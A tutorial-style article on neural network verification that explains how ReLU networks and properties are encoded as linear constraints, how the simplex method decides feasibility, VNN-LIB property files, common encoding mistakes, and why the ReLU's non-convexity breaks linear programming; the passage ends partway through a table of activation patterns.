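# Encoding ReLU Neural Networks as Linear Constraints, and Why the ReLU Defeats the Simplex Method

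## ReLU networks, verification queries and linear programming

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as pixel values or sensor readings, and computes another list of numbers, such as one score per possible decision. Engineers choose the function's general shape, and a training procedure adjusts its weights until the outputs fit a finite set of examples. Neural network verification is the attempt to prove properties of the trained function on inputs outside those examples, ideally on every input in some range. Much of this work concerns networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which compute max(0, x). Nearly everything in such a network is linear, and mathematicians have had good methods for linear constraints since the 1940s.

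### A network, layer by layer

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer by a weight matrix A, a bias vector b and an activation function g. The layer maps an input vector x to g(Ax + b). A feedforward network is a sequence of layers in which each layer's output is the next layer's input. In a ReLU network, every activation function is either the ReLU, applied to each entry separately, or the identity, which mostly appears at the output.

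Each neuron's computation can be split into two steps. The neuron first takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and adds its bias, which gives the pre-activation, p. The ReLU then produces the post-activation, f = max(0, p). When p is positive, f equals p and the ReLU is active. When p is negative, f is 0 and the ReLU is inactive. At p = 0, both cases give f = 0.

Even tiny networks can be hard to understand. Bollig gives an example with three ReLUs and weights of 0, 1 and −1 that computes the larger of its two inputs. Replacing these weights with values like 0.33 and 1.13 makes it much harder to tell what function the network computes, although its output for any given inputs is still easy to calculate (the inputs 3 and 2 give 3.049).

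The example from here on is smaller still, with one input x between −1 and 1, two ReLUs and one output z:

```
p1 = x          f1 = max(0, p1)
p2 = x − 1/2    f2 = max(0, p2)
z  = f1 − 2·f2
```

In Bollig's terms, the first layer has weights 1 and 1, biases 0 and −1/2, and the ReLU. The second has weights 1 and −2, bias 0, and the identity. Three evaluations:

| x | p1 | f1 | p2 | f2 | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
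| −1 | −1 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The output z is linear between these points. It stays at 0 until x = 0, then climbs to 0.5 at x = 0.5. There the second ReLU becomes active, and z falls back to 0 because each further unit of x adds 1 through f1 and subtracts 2 through f2. The true maximum is therefore 0.5. We can find it here by sketching the function, but sketches stop helping beyond two or three inputs.

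### Verification queries

Suppose the property to verify is that z ≤ 0.6 for every x in [−1, 1]. A verification query is the question of whether any allowed input violates the property, which here means making z greater than 0.6. The answer SAT, short for satisfiable, means that such an input exists. A solver normally returns that input too, so anyone can check it by running the network. UNSAT means that no such input exists and the property holds. The correct answer for this example is UNSAT.

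Choosing what to verify is itself a problem. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, points out that nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat, so proving an image classifier "correct" is not a realistic goal. People can state narrower properties precisely, such as robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the decision. Other properties concern safety. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and proved, among other properties, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

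Testing can find a violation, with luck, but it can never establish that there is none. The three evaluations above all came out below 0.6. They would have come out exactly the same if the network had three more ReLUs that added this to z:

```
100·max(0, x − 0.70) − 200·max(0, x − 0.71) + 100·max(0, x − 0.72)
```

The extra term is 0 everywhere except between 0.70 and 0.72, where it forms a spike of height 1. At x = 0.71 the altered network outputs 1.29. A tester who tries every multiple of 0.1 from −1 to 1 misses the spike, and a uniformly random input has less than a 1% chance of exposing the violation. The spike is artificial, but trained networks can also err when an input is changed slightly, which is the observation Katz and colleagues start from.

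Two words describe what one can expect of a verification method. A sound method never declares a false property proved. A complete method always reaches a definite answer if it has enough time. The two come apart easily, since a program that replies "unknown" to every query is perfectly sound and of no use to anyone. Exact verification is both sound and complete. (Katz and colleagues ask slightly more of soundness: a SAT answer has to be right as well.)

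### Linear programs

Everything in the example is linear except the two max operations. A linear constraint compares a weighted sum of variables with a constant, using =, ≤ or ≥. A linear program (LP) is the problem of finding values for the variables that satisfy a set of linear constraints. It may also include an objective, which is a weighted sum to maximize or minimize.

The points that satisfy a linear inequality in two variables lie on one side of a straight line. With more variables, the line becomes a flat surface. The points that satisfy every constraint form the feasible region, which is convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two of its points lies inside it. If the region is bounded, it is a polytope, the general version of a polygon. A vertex is a corner of the region, a point that does not lie between two other points of the region.

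Three facts make LPs tractable.

- If an optimum exists and the region has vertices, then some vertex attains the optimum. Picture a ruler that slides across a polygon in the direction of the objective. The last thing it touches is a corner, or a whole edge including the corners at its ends. An infinite search thus shrinks to a finite one.
- A local optimum is also a global one. If a better point existed anywhere, the segment towards it would stay inside the region, and the objective would start to improve with the first small step along it. A search can therefore stop as soon as no small step helps.
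- If the constraints have no solution, a short proof of that exists.

In a linear program, every local optimum is global and answers have short proofs. Adding ReLU conditions removes both guarantees, which causes most of the difficulty in exact verification.

The fact about short proofs is Farkas' lemma. Write all the constraints in the form "weighted sum ≥ constant", or Ax ≥ b for short. The lemma asserts that exactly one of two things is true. Either some x satisfies all the constraints, or there are non-negative multipliers y, one per constraint, with yᵀA = 0 and yᵀb > 0. In the second case, if one multiplies each constraint by its number and adds them up, all the variables cancel and what remains is "0 ≥ some positive number". Three constraints from Albarghouthi's book can serve as an illustration:

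```
 x +  y ≥ 0      (times 3)
−x − 2y ≥ 2      (times 2)
−x +  y ≥ 1      (times 1)
```

The x terms on the left add up to 3 − 2 − 1 = 0, and the y terms to 3 − 4 + 1 = 0. The right side adds up to 0 + 4 + 1 = 5. A solution would imply 0 ≥ 5, so none exists. Checking the multipliers takes only addition, though finding them may take work.

### The simplex method as a feasibility test

George Dantzig invented the simplex method in 1947. The textbook version has two phases. The first finds a point that satisfies the constraints, and the second improves the objective from there. Answering a verification query only requires determining whether a violating input exists, so Katz and colleagues need just the first phase.

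The method begins by rewriting every inequality as an equation plus a bound on a new variable. Albarghouthi works through the constraints x + y ≥ 0, −2x + y ≥ 2 and −10x + y ≥ −5, which become:

```
s1 =    x + y     s1 ≥ 0
s2 =  −2x + y     s2 ≥ 2
s3 = −10x + y     s3 ≥ −5
```

The variables on the left of the equations are basic, and those on the right are non-basic. The equations form the tableau. The solver keeps a current value for every variable, initially 0. It chooses the values of the non-basic variables, and the equations determine the values of the basic ones. The equations therefore always hold, and only the bounds can be violated.

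At the start one bound does fail, because s2 is 0 and should be at least 2. The solver cannot change a basic variable directly. It has to find a non-basic variable with room to push s2 in the right direction. Neither x nor y has any bounds, so either would do, and Albarghouthi takes x. A pivot now exchanges the roles of s2 and x. Solving the second equation for x, and substituting the result into the other two, gives a new tableau:

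```
x  = 0.5y − 0.5·s2
s1 = 1.5y − 0.5·s2
s3 =  −4y +   5·s2
```

The rearranged system has the same solutions, but s2 is now non-basic, so the solver can update it from 0 to 2. Each basic variable changes by 2 times the coefficient of s2 in its equation, which takes x to −1, s1 to −1 and s3 to 10.

This brings s2 within its bounds but pushes s1 below its lower bound of 0. A second round pivots s1 with y and raises s1 to 0. The values are then x = −2/3, y = 2/3, s1 = 0, s2 = 2 and s3 = 22/3. Every bound holds, so the method stops and returns SAT with these values as the solution.

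The general rules are no more complicated. Take a row x_i = Σ c_k·x_k and a non-basic variable x_j whose coefficient c_j is not 0. The pivot replaces the row by

```
x_j = x_i / c_j − Σ (c_k / c_j)·x_k     (sum over all k except j)
```

and substitutes this expression for x_j in the other rows. An update that adds δ to a non-basic variable also adds δ·c to each basic variable, where c is the non-basic variable's coefficient in that row.

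The method stops with UNSAT when some basic variable is out of bounds and no non-basic variable in its row can move in a direction that would bring it closer to them. This happens with the three infeasible constraints from the previous subsection. Call their left-hand sides s1, s2 and s3, with lower bounds 0, 2 and 1. After two pivots, one row of the tableau is s3 = −3·s1 − 2·s2. With s1 and s2 at their lower bounds, s3 is −4, which is below its lower bound of 1. Only a decrease in s1 or s2 could raise s3, and neither can go any lower. The search also produces the Farkas proof, because this row can be rearranged as 3·s1 + 2·s2 + s3 = 0, whose coefficients 3, 2 and 1 are the multipliers used above.

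The simplex method can cycle forever if pivots are chosen carelessly. Bland's rule prevents this by putting the variables in a fixed order and always picking the first eligible one, both for the variable that needs repair and for the variable it is swapped with in the pivot. Under this rule, no set of basic variables ever repeats, and there are only finitely many such sets, so the method must terminate. Simplex is therefore sound and complete for purely linear constraints.

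### How fast linear programming is

Computer scientists consider a problem efficiently solvable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. LP is such a problem. *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (2026) credits the first two polynomial-time algorithms for LP to Khachiyan in 1979 (the ellipsoid method) and Karmarkar in 1984 (an interior point method). The bounds for these algorithms depend on how many digits the numbers in the problem have. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of arithmetic operations depends only on the number of variables and constraints. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that finding such an algorithm for LP was a famous open problem until OpenAI released one on 24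 November 2026.

The simplex method works very well in practice but badly in the worst case. The classic bad case is the Klee–Minty cube, a distorted cube in n dimensions. In the optimising version of the method, Dantzig's original rule for choosing pivots visits all 2ⁿ vertices of this cube, which takes 4,095 pivots for n = 12. *U-Examples* (2026) compares other rules on the same problem. Bland's rule needs 465 pivots, a random choice among the improving pivots needs about 20 on average, and the "steepest edge" rule needs one. Even Dantzig's rule needs only 2n − 1 pivots after a harmless rescaling of the constraints. The slowdown on this cube therefore depends on the pivot rule and the scaling, but *Finding Short Paths on Simple Polytopes* (2026) notes that essentially every well-studied rule has superpolynomial worst cases.

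A second OpenAI result of the same date rules out a perfect rule, at least for textbook simplex, which walks from vertex to vertex along the edges of the region. It disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture by showing that on some polytopes, even the shortest path between two vertices has more edges than any polynomial in the number of constraints and dimensions allows. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, expects little practical effect. The smallest polytope in the construction has dimension 10^(10^19), according to a figure Huiberts got from an AI. More importantly, working solvers differ from textbook simplex. For example, they perturb the bounds slightly, and Huiberts had already helped to show that simplex methods with such perturbations run in polynomial time. The new lower bound also does not directly apply to the feasibility form used in verification,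 because that form passes through points that violate bounds and so does not walk along the region's edges.

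## Writing the network and the property as constraints

The simplex method takes a list of equations and bounds as input. A ReLU network translates into such a list almost mechanically, except that each ReLU adds one non-linear condition. The resulting constraints have a solution if and only if some allowed input violates the property. The translation takes five steps.

1. Create a variable for each input and each output, and two variables, p and f, for each ReLU.
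2. For each ReLU, write an equation that sets p to the weighted sum of the previous layer's values plus the bias. Do the same for each output.
3. For each ReLU, add the condition f = max(0, p).
4. Add the bounds on the inputs.
5. Add the negation of the property.

Katz and colleagues call p the backward-facing variable and f the forward-facing one, because p connects a neuron to the layer before it and f to the layer after. Using two variables keeps the non-linear part small, because all the weights and biases go into linear equations and each max condition relates only one p to one f. Some solvers accept that condition directly, while others need it rewritten, for instance with a variable that can only be 0 or 1.

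For the running example and the property z ≤ 0.6, the steps give this system:

```
−1 ≤ x ≤ 1         linear        input bounds
p1 = x             linear        first layer
p2 = x − 1/2       linear        first layer
f1 = max(0, p1)    NOT LINEAR    first ReLU
f2 = max(0, p2)    NOT LINEAR    second ReLU
z  = f1 − 2·f2     linear        output layer
z  ≥ 0.6           linear        negated property
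```

The negation of z ≤ 0.6 is z > 0.6, but the last line uses ≥ because linear programs only allow non-strict inequalities. This is valid here because if no input reaches 0.6, none exceeds it. The system has no solution because z never exceeds 0.5.

### ReLU-linear programs and their size

Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, call such a system a ReLU-linear program. It is a finite set of constraints, each in one of two forms:

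```
b + c1·x1 + … + cm·xm  ≤  y
max(0, b + c1·x1 + … + cm·xm)  =  y
```

The constants are rational numbers, and a solution assigns real values to the variables so that all the constraints hold. An equation counts as two inequalities. Their second form puts the weighted sum directly inside the max instead of using a separate variable p. Using p adds one variable and one equation per ReLU and changes nothing else. Without constraints of the second form, the system is an ordinary linear program.

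Sälzer and Lange show that the program's size is linear in the combined size of the network and the property. Each neuron contributes one constraint, with one term for each incoming connection. They also show why the translation is exact. Running the network on a violating input gives a value at every neuron, and those values solve the program. Conversely, the input part of any solution is a violating input.

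The prototype aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues studied have five inputs, 300 ReLUs in six layers of 50, and five outputs. The encoding therefore has 610 variables, 305 linear equations and 300 ReLU conditions, plus a few constraints for the property. The equations contain about 13,000 weights.

The intermediate variables keep the encoding this small. Without them, each output would have to be written as a single formula in the inputs, by substituting each neuron's formula into the next layer. Every neuron feeds all 50 neurons of the next layer, so each substitution multiplies the number of copies by 50. The formula for one output would contain 50⁶, or about 15.6 billion, copies of first-layer ReLUs.

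### Encoding properties

Most properties have the form "if the input is in the set X, then the output is in the set Y", the formulation used in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020). The query requires the input to be in X and the output to be outside Y.

An output threshold such as z ≤ 0.6 is the easiest case because its negation is a single inequality. A range takes more care. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a cruise-control network that should always recommend an acceleration between −3 and 1. A violation is an acceleration below −3 *or* above 1. No single set of linear constraints can express that "or", so the simplest approach is to run two queries, one for each inequality. The property holds if both are UNSAT.

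Local robustness leads to a longer "or". Suppose a classifier computes ten scores, y0 to y9, and assigns the label with the highest score. It labels a particular image a as a 7, and the property is that no change of up to δ per pixel alters this label. The query is:

```
a_i − δ ≤ x_i ≤ a_i + δ                        for every pixel i
y0 ≥ y7  or  y1 ≥ y7  or  …  or  y9 ≥ y7       (nine rivals)
```

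The property is that y7 is greater than every other output, so its negation is that at least one other output is greater than or equal to y7. The negation can be split into nine queries, one for each other output. If any of them is SAT, the classifier is not robust at a. One normally also limits each pixel to its valid range, so that the solver does not return an image with negative brightness.

The box around a is linear because it limits each pixel separately. Liu and colleagues point out that a limit on the *sum* of the changes is also linear. Encoding it takes an extra variable t_i per pixel, with t_i ≥ x_i − a_i and t_i ≥ a_i − x_i, and a constraint that the t_i add up to at most δ. A limit on the Euclidean distance involves squares, so it can't be written as linear constraints.

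Local robustness concerns one chosen point. Global robustness demands that *any* two nearby inputs give similar outputs, and since a query about it has to compare two runs of the network, it needs two copies. For the running example, take the property that inputs at most 0.1 apart give outputs at most 0.15 apart. The encoding writes out the network's constraints twice, once with x, p1, f1, p2, f2, z and once with a second set x′, p1′ and so on. It then adds:

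```
−0.1 ≤ x − x′ ≤ 0.1
z − z′ ≥ 0.15
```

One direction is enough for the outputs, because swapping the two copies gives the other. The query is UNSAT, since z never changes faster than x does. The drawback is that the query has four ReLUs instead of two.

Global robustness needs a weaker definition for classifiers. Any classifier that uses more than one label has a decision boundary, with inputs arbitrarily close together on either side. Requiring every nearby pair of inputs to share a label would therefore rule out every useful classifier. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, mention a variant that allows labels to change near the boundary.

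Other properties also use two copies. Bollig expresses fairness as the requirement that two applicants who differ only in sensitive features such as gender get the same decision. Equivalence instead uses two different networks with the same input, for example to show that a small network can safely replace a large one.

### Which other layers fit

Real networks also contain layers other than fully connected layers and ReLUs. Many of these are affine, meaning that each output is a weighted sum of inputs plus a constant, so linear equations are enough to encode them.

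A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image. Bollig treats the convolution as an ordinary layer in which most weights are 0. The filter's weights are repeated at each position, so the encoding has more coefficients than the filter has trained weights. A 3 × 3 filter has nine weights, but it fits in 676 positions on a 28 × 28 image, which gives 676 equations with nine terms each. Average pooling replaces a block of values with their mean, which is also a weighted sum.

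Batch normalisation rescales each value v inside the network:

```
output = γ·(v − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β
```

During training, μ and σ² are the mean and variance of v over the current batch of examples. At inference, when the trained network is in use, they are stored constants, as are γ, β and ε. The formula is then a constant times v plus another constant, so one can merge it into the preceding layer's weights and bias.

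Max-pooling keeps the largest value in a block. It is not affine, but it can be built from ReLUs, using an identity that Liu and colleagues give:

```
max(a, b) = b + max(0, a − b)
```

For a block of four values, taking the maximum of each of two pairs and then the maximum of the two results uses three ReLUs. ReLUs can also express absolute values, since |v| = max(0, v) + max(0, −v), and the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small constant instead of replacing them with 0. Taking a maximum can also make the "or" in a robustness query part of the network. Eight extra ReLUs compute the maximum of the nine rival scores, and the query becomes whether that maximum is at least y7.

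Many classifiers end with a softmax layer, which turns scores into probabilities by replacing each score y_i with e^(y_i) and dividing by the sum of these exponentials. No finite number of ReLUs reproduces an exponential exactly. Fortunately, softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the label with the highest score also has the highest probability. If the property is only about the label, one can delete the layer. If the property is that some label gets a probability of at least 0.9, one usually cannot. (With just two labels it still works, because the condition reduces to a difference between the scores of at least ln 9, or about 2.2.)

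Linear constraints can't encode sigmoid and tanh activations exactly, because their graphs are curved. They also can't exactly encode the multiplication of two computed values, which the attention layers in language models use. Attention also uses softmax in the middle of the network, where it can't be dropped. Verifiers can still handle such networks by enclosing these functions between linear bounds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on the field's annual contest, describes the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, as working with such bounds on a wide range of functions.

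Inputs with only a few possible values are awkward too. Cordeiro and colleagues discuss a yes/no input that a network receives as 0 or 1. Encoding "x = 0 or x = 1" exactly adds another case distinction, so people commonly write 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 instead. An UNSAT answer still proves the property, since the interval contains both 0 and 1. But a SAT answer may have x = 0.97, which isn't a possible input and so doesn't disprove the property.

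### ONNX and VNN-LIB

In practice, most people give a solver one file for the network and another for the property instead of typing out the constraints, and the solver creates the p and f variables itself. The *Marabou Tutorial* slides introduce one such solver and show both this method and a Python interface for declaring variables, bounds and equations by hand.

The network file is usually in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a format that the main machine learning frameworks can export. It describes a network as a graph of operations, such as matrix multiplication or ReLU, with arrays of numbers passing between them. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) counts 193 operations in ONNX. The first version of VNN-LIB, the usual format for properties, covered 21 of them, including all the layers discussed above except attention.

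VNN-LIB borrows its bracketed notation from SMT-LIB, an older format for logic solvers. In version 2.0, the running example's property file looks like this:

```
(vnnlib-version 2.0)
(declare-network net
  (declare-input  X real [1])
  (declare-output Z real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= Z[0] 0.6))
```

The file declares that the network has one input and one output, but it contains no weights. The solver searches for an input that makes all the assertions true.

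*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists four serious gaps in version 1.0, which had become the standard format despite them. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, so solvers accepted incompatible variants. It could refer to only one network, with one input array and one output array. It could not specify number types. It also had no formal semantics, so nobody could prove that a solver or a translation tool treated a file correctly.

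Daggitt announced the new version in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (December 2025), and Roy and colleagues set out its theory the following May. A query can now involve several networks, networks with several inputs and outputs, and values inside a network. In the running example, a query could constrain p2.

Support for several networks matters most for properties like global robustness. Under version 1.0, people had to merge two copies into one large ONNX file before verification. The solver then could not tell that the halves were identical, and the file it checked was not the one in use. In version 2.0, a second declaration can simply state that it is equal to the first:

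```
(declare-network copy
  (equal-to net)
  (declare-input  X2 real [1])
  (declare-output Z2 real [1]))
(assert (<= (- X[0] X2[0]) 0.1))
(assert (>= (- X[0] X2[0]) -0.1))
(assert (>= (- Z[0] Z2[0]) 0.15))
```

Anything the solver derives about one copy, such as bounds on its neurons, can help with the other. A similar keyword, `isomorphic-to`, is for networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining.

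The word `real` in these files is also new. Networks run on floating-point numbers, which are rounded, while many solvers reason about exact real numbers. An author who writes `real` explicitly permits the solver to use exact arithmetic and accepts that the answer may be wrong for the network as it runs. The author can instead name a floating-point type, such as `float32`.

Adoption has been quick but incomplete. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the 2026 competition's regular track came with a version 2.0 file, and that the tools could handle most of them. Tools used the version 1.0 file when they did not support a construct. The organisers want to move fully to 2.0 next year. The VNN-LIB project also keeps a searchable database of what each solver supports, which it fills by querying the solvers.

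### Common mistakes

A wrong encoding often produces no error message. The solver correctly answers a different query from the intended one, so one has to know what each mistake looks like in the results.

One mistake is forgetting to negate the property. VNN-LIB has "and" and "or" but no "not", so whoever writes the file must work out the negation by hand. Conventions have also differed. Demarchi and colleagues describe the output condition as the safe zone, whereas the competition reads the whole file as the description of a counterexample. If the running example's file says z ≤ 0.6 instead of z ≥ 0.6, the solver answers SAT and might return x = −1. Running the network on that input gives z = 0, which satisfies the property, so the mistake is easy to spot. It is much harder to spot when the property is false for every input, as with z ≤ −0.1, because the un-negated query then returns UNSAT,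 the same answer a correct query gives when the property holds.

*Using unnormalised bounds.* Software often rescales inputs before passing them to a network, and Alberti and colleagues note that this step is usually not part of the network file. In the aircraft networks, the distance to the other aircraft ranges from 0 to 60,760 feet. The tutorial for Vehicle, a specification language, normalises each of these networks' inputs by subtracting a mean and dividing by the width of the range, so bounds in feet would be far outside anything the network normally receives. MathWorks warns that the competition's versions of these networks require rescaling of both inputs and outputs.

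The running example shows how this can produce a false proof. Suppose x comes from a sensor reading t between 0 and 100, with x = t/50 − 1, and the property is that z ≤ 0.4 for readings from 50 to 75. The correct bounds are 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5, and the property fails because z is 0.5 at x = 0.5. If the bounds are mistakenly written as 50 ≤ x ≤ 75, z lies between −74 and −49, and the solver returns UNSAT. Normalisation like this is affine, so it can be added to the network as an extra first layer. This is safer because the bounds can then be stated in the original units. Vehicle lets users write the normalisation into the specification for the same reason.

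*Mishandling strict inequalities.* Replacing > with ≥ in the negated property can produce a false counterexample, but never a false proof. If the property is z ≤ 0.5, the query z ≥ 0.5 is SAT at x = 0.5, where z = 0.5 and the property holds. Such a false counterexample lies exactly on the threshold. Querying z ≥ 0.500001 instead avoids it, but an UNSAT answer then no longer rules out violations smaller than the margin. Katz and colleagues note that extended versions of the simplex method handle strict inequalities directly. Ties cause the same problem in classifiers. The robustness query above counts a tie as a violation, but Bollig's classifier gives a tie to the lowest-numbered label, so its output may still be correct.

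If batch normalisation is exported in training mode, the layer computes μ and σ² from whatever batch it receives, so it is no longer affine. The symptom is that the output for one input depends on which other inputs are in the batch. If the batch is a single input to a fully connected layer, each value equals its own mean, so v − μ is 0 and the layer outputs β whatever the input is.

Two quick tests catch most of these errors. The first is to run a few raw inputs through the deployed software and compare the results with those of the exported network, using the same normalisation as the query. This catches mistakes in scaling and batch normalisation, as well as faults in the conversion to ONNX, which Cordeiro and colleagues describe as largely manual and unverified. The second is to run a query whose answer is already known. If the threshold in the running example is lowered from 0.6 to 0.4,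 the solver should return SAT and an x between 0.4 and 0.6.

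## Why max(0, x) takes the problem outside linear programming

After the translation, the only obstacle to using the simplex method is the condition f = max(0, p), which appears once per ReLU. Its graph is two linear pieces that meet at the origin, so the difficulty comes entirely from the bend there.

### The midpoint test

The ReLU's graph is not convex. A convex set contains the whole segment between any two of its points. The points (−1, 0) and (1, 1) lie on the graph, because max(0, −1) = 0 and max(0, 1) = 1, but their midpoint (0, 0.5) does not, because max(0, 0) = 0.

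The feasible region of a set of linear constraints is convex, so any linear constraints on p and f that allow (−1, 0) and (1, 1) must also allow their midpoint, (0, 0.5). But the ReLU outputs 0 when p = 0, so no number of linear constraints can describe it exactly. Adding variables that can take any real value doesn't help. If one choice of their values allows (−1, 0) and another allows (1, 1), the average of the two choices allows (0, 0.5). This argument doesn't apply to variables that can only be 0 or 1, because the average of 0 and 1 is neither.

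The running network as a whole fails the same test. It maps x = 0 and x = 1 to 0, but the midpoint of those two points, (0.5, 0), lies below the graph because the network maps 0.5 to 0.5. It also maps −1 to 0 and 0.5 to 0.5, but the midpoint of those two points, (−0.25, 0.25), lies above the graph because the network maps −0.25 to 0. The output z is therefore neither convex nor concave in x.

Non-convexity is not fatal in itself. A linear objective has the same maximum over a set as over its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. For the pairs (x, z) of the running network, the hull is a triangle with corners (−1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0):

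```
z ≥ 0
z ≤ (x + 1)/3
z ≤ 1 − x
```

Maximising z over this triangle gives exactly 0.5, but we could write down the inequalities only because we already knew the corner (0.5, 0.5), which is the answer we were looking for.

### The two halves of the condition

The equation f = max(0, p) combines two inequalities:

```
f ≥ max(0, p)    means    f ≥ 0  and  f ≥ p
f ≤ max(0, p)    means    f ≤ 0  or   f ≤ p
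```

The upper line describes the points on or above the graph. They form a convex set, and an LP can include both inequalities directly. The lower line describes the points on or below the graph. Its "or" allows (−1, 0) and (1, 1) but not their midpoint, (0, 0.5), so this set is not convex and an LP cannot express it.

Suppose we keep only the convex half of each ReLU in the running network and ask whether z can reach 0.6. The simplex method might return x = 0, f1 = 0.6 and f2 = 0, which gives z = 0.6 and satisfies every remaining constraint, but the real network outputs 0 at x = 0. Because f1 now has no upper limit, z can be arbitrarily large.

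The second ReLU causes no such problem. Since z = f1 − 2·f2, increasing f2 lowers z, which makes the query harder to satisfy. The best choice for f2 is therefore the smallest value that satisfies f2 ≥ 0 and f2 ≥ p2, which is max(0, p2). For this query, those two linear inequalities can replace the second ReLU without changing the answer. If the property were a lower bound on z, the first ReLU, rather than the second, could be replaced this way.

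This favorable case is rarer in deeper networks, because a neuron in an early layer usually affects the output along many paths, some raising it and others lowering it. The query then does not push f in a single direction.

### Input-convex networks

*Input Convex Neural Networks* (Amos, Xu and Kolter, 2016) introduced networks in which the product of the weights along any path from a ReLU to the output is non-negative. To ensure this, the weights between hidden layers, and from the last hidden layer to the output, must be non-negative. Biases, first-layer weights, and the weights on connections that run directly from the input to later layers can have any sign.

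The output of such a network is a convex function of its input. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, and applying a ReLU keeps it convex because the ReLU is convex and never decreases. The same argument applies to each layer.

To minimise the output, it is enough to solve an LP that contains only the convex half of each ReLU. Liu, Kronqvist and Oliveira (2026) prove this by induction in *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation*. They compare any feasible solution of the LP with a real run of the network on the same input. In the first layer, every f is at least its true value. If that holds in one layer, the non-negative weights ensure that every p in the next layer, and so every f, is also at least its true value. The LP's output is therefore never below the real one. The real run is itself a feasible solution of the LP, so the two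 minima are equal. A single negative weight breaks the induction because it turns an overestimate in one layer into an underestimate in the next.

Changing the weight −2 in the running network to 2 makes the network input-convex. The output z = f1 + 2·f2 is then 0 for x ≤ 0 and rises to 2 at x = 1. The LP finds the minimum, 0, which proves properties such as z ≥ −0.1. It can't prove z ≤ 2.1, because maximising z raises both f1 and f2.

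There is another shortcut for that direction, because a convex function on a box reaches its maximum at a corner. It is enough to run the network at x = −1 and x = 1, which gives 0 and 2. With d inputs, the box has 2^d corners, which is 32 for the five inputs of the aircraft networks but 2^784 for a 28 × 28 image. Liu, Kronqvist and Oliveira turn the corner values into linear constraints that bound the output from above. Combined with the LP's bound from below, these constraints give the exact convex hull of the network's graph. They note that nobody knows a comparable construction for general ReLU networks.

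They also compared the two kinds of network on a small task, approximating x² between −2 and 2 with two hidden layers of four neurons each. They replaced the exact ReLUs with linear constraints, then fixed x at steps of 0.01 and minimised the output. The LP's minimum fell well below the true output for the ordinary network, but matched it everywhere for the input-convex network.

For verification, the exception is narrow. Input-convex networks only fit data well if the underlying relationship is roughly convex (or concave, after a change of sign). A robustness query on a classifier also checks whether a rival score can overtake the correct one, which means maximising the rival score. Even if every score were a convex function of the image, the LP could minimise the rival score but not maximise it. Amos and colleagues don't recommend the LP even for minimisation, because it has a variable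 for every neuron and involves large, dense matrices. They use gradient-based methods, which convexity makes reliable.

### The condition as a product

The ReLU can also be written without "max" or "or":

```
f ≥ 0,    f − p ≥ 0,    f·(f − p) = 0
```

The product f(f − p) is 0 only if one of its factors is 0, so either f = 0 (inactive) or f = p (active). The midpoint (0, 0.5) violates this condition because the product there is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Mathematicians call this kind of constraint a complementarity condition, which *LEVIS* (2024) writes as 0 ≤ f ⊥ f − p ≥ 0.

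*E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) derives the condition from a small optimisation problem. The value max(0, p) is the non-negative number closest to p, so it minimises ½(f − p)² subject to f ≥ 0. The standard optimality conditions for this problem introduce a multiplier q for the constraint and require f − p = q, q ≥ 0 and f·q = 0. Substituting f − p for q gives the three conditions above.

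*Stability Analysis of Complementarity Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) shows that, for a fixed input, these conditions have exactly one solution across the whole network. That solution consists of the values the network computes when run on that input. The difficulty arises only when the input can vary, as in a verification query.

The product form has no variables restricted to 0 and 1, so a general solver for smooth non-linear problems can work with it. In *Modeling Design and Control Problems Involving Neural Network Surrogates*, Yang, Balaprakash and Leyffer (2021) could handle much larger networks this way than with 0/1 variables, but could guarantee only local optimality. *LEVIS* warns that these solvers may even stop at a point where a small permitted step would still improve the objective.

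Li and colleagues use the product form only to search for violations, where this weakness does no harm. Every exact solution of the conditions is a real run of the network, so a violation found this way is genuine. To show that no violation exists, they rely on a separate method that bounds the output. In practice, they let each product exceed 0 by up to a tolerance between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁵, and report that this changes the computed output by less than 10⁻⁵. A single neuron can have a larger error, since at p = 0 a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ allows f = 0.0001 instead of 0. It is therefore prudent to check any violating input the solver returns by running the network on it.

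### One linear program per activation pattern

An activation pattern fixes each ReLU as active or inactive, which turns its condition into linear constraints:

```
active:      f = p    and    p ≥ 0
inactive:    f = 0    and    p ≤ 0
```

Once every ReLU is fixed, the query is an ordinary LP. The running network has two ReLUs and therefore four patterns:

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Inputs | Output | Maximum of z |
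|---|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | z = 0 | 0 |
| active | inactive | 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 | z = x | 0.5 |
| active | active | 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1 | z = 1 − x | 0.5 |
| inactive | active | none | – | – |

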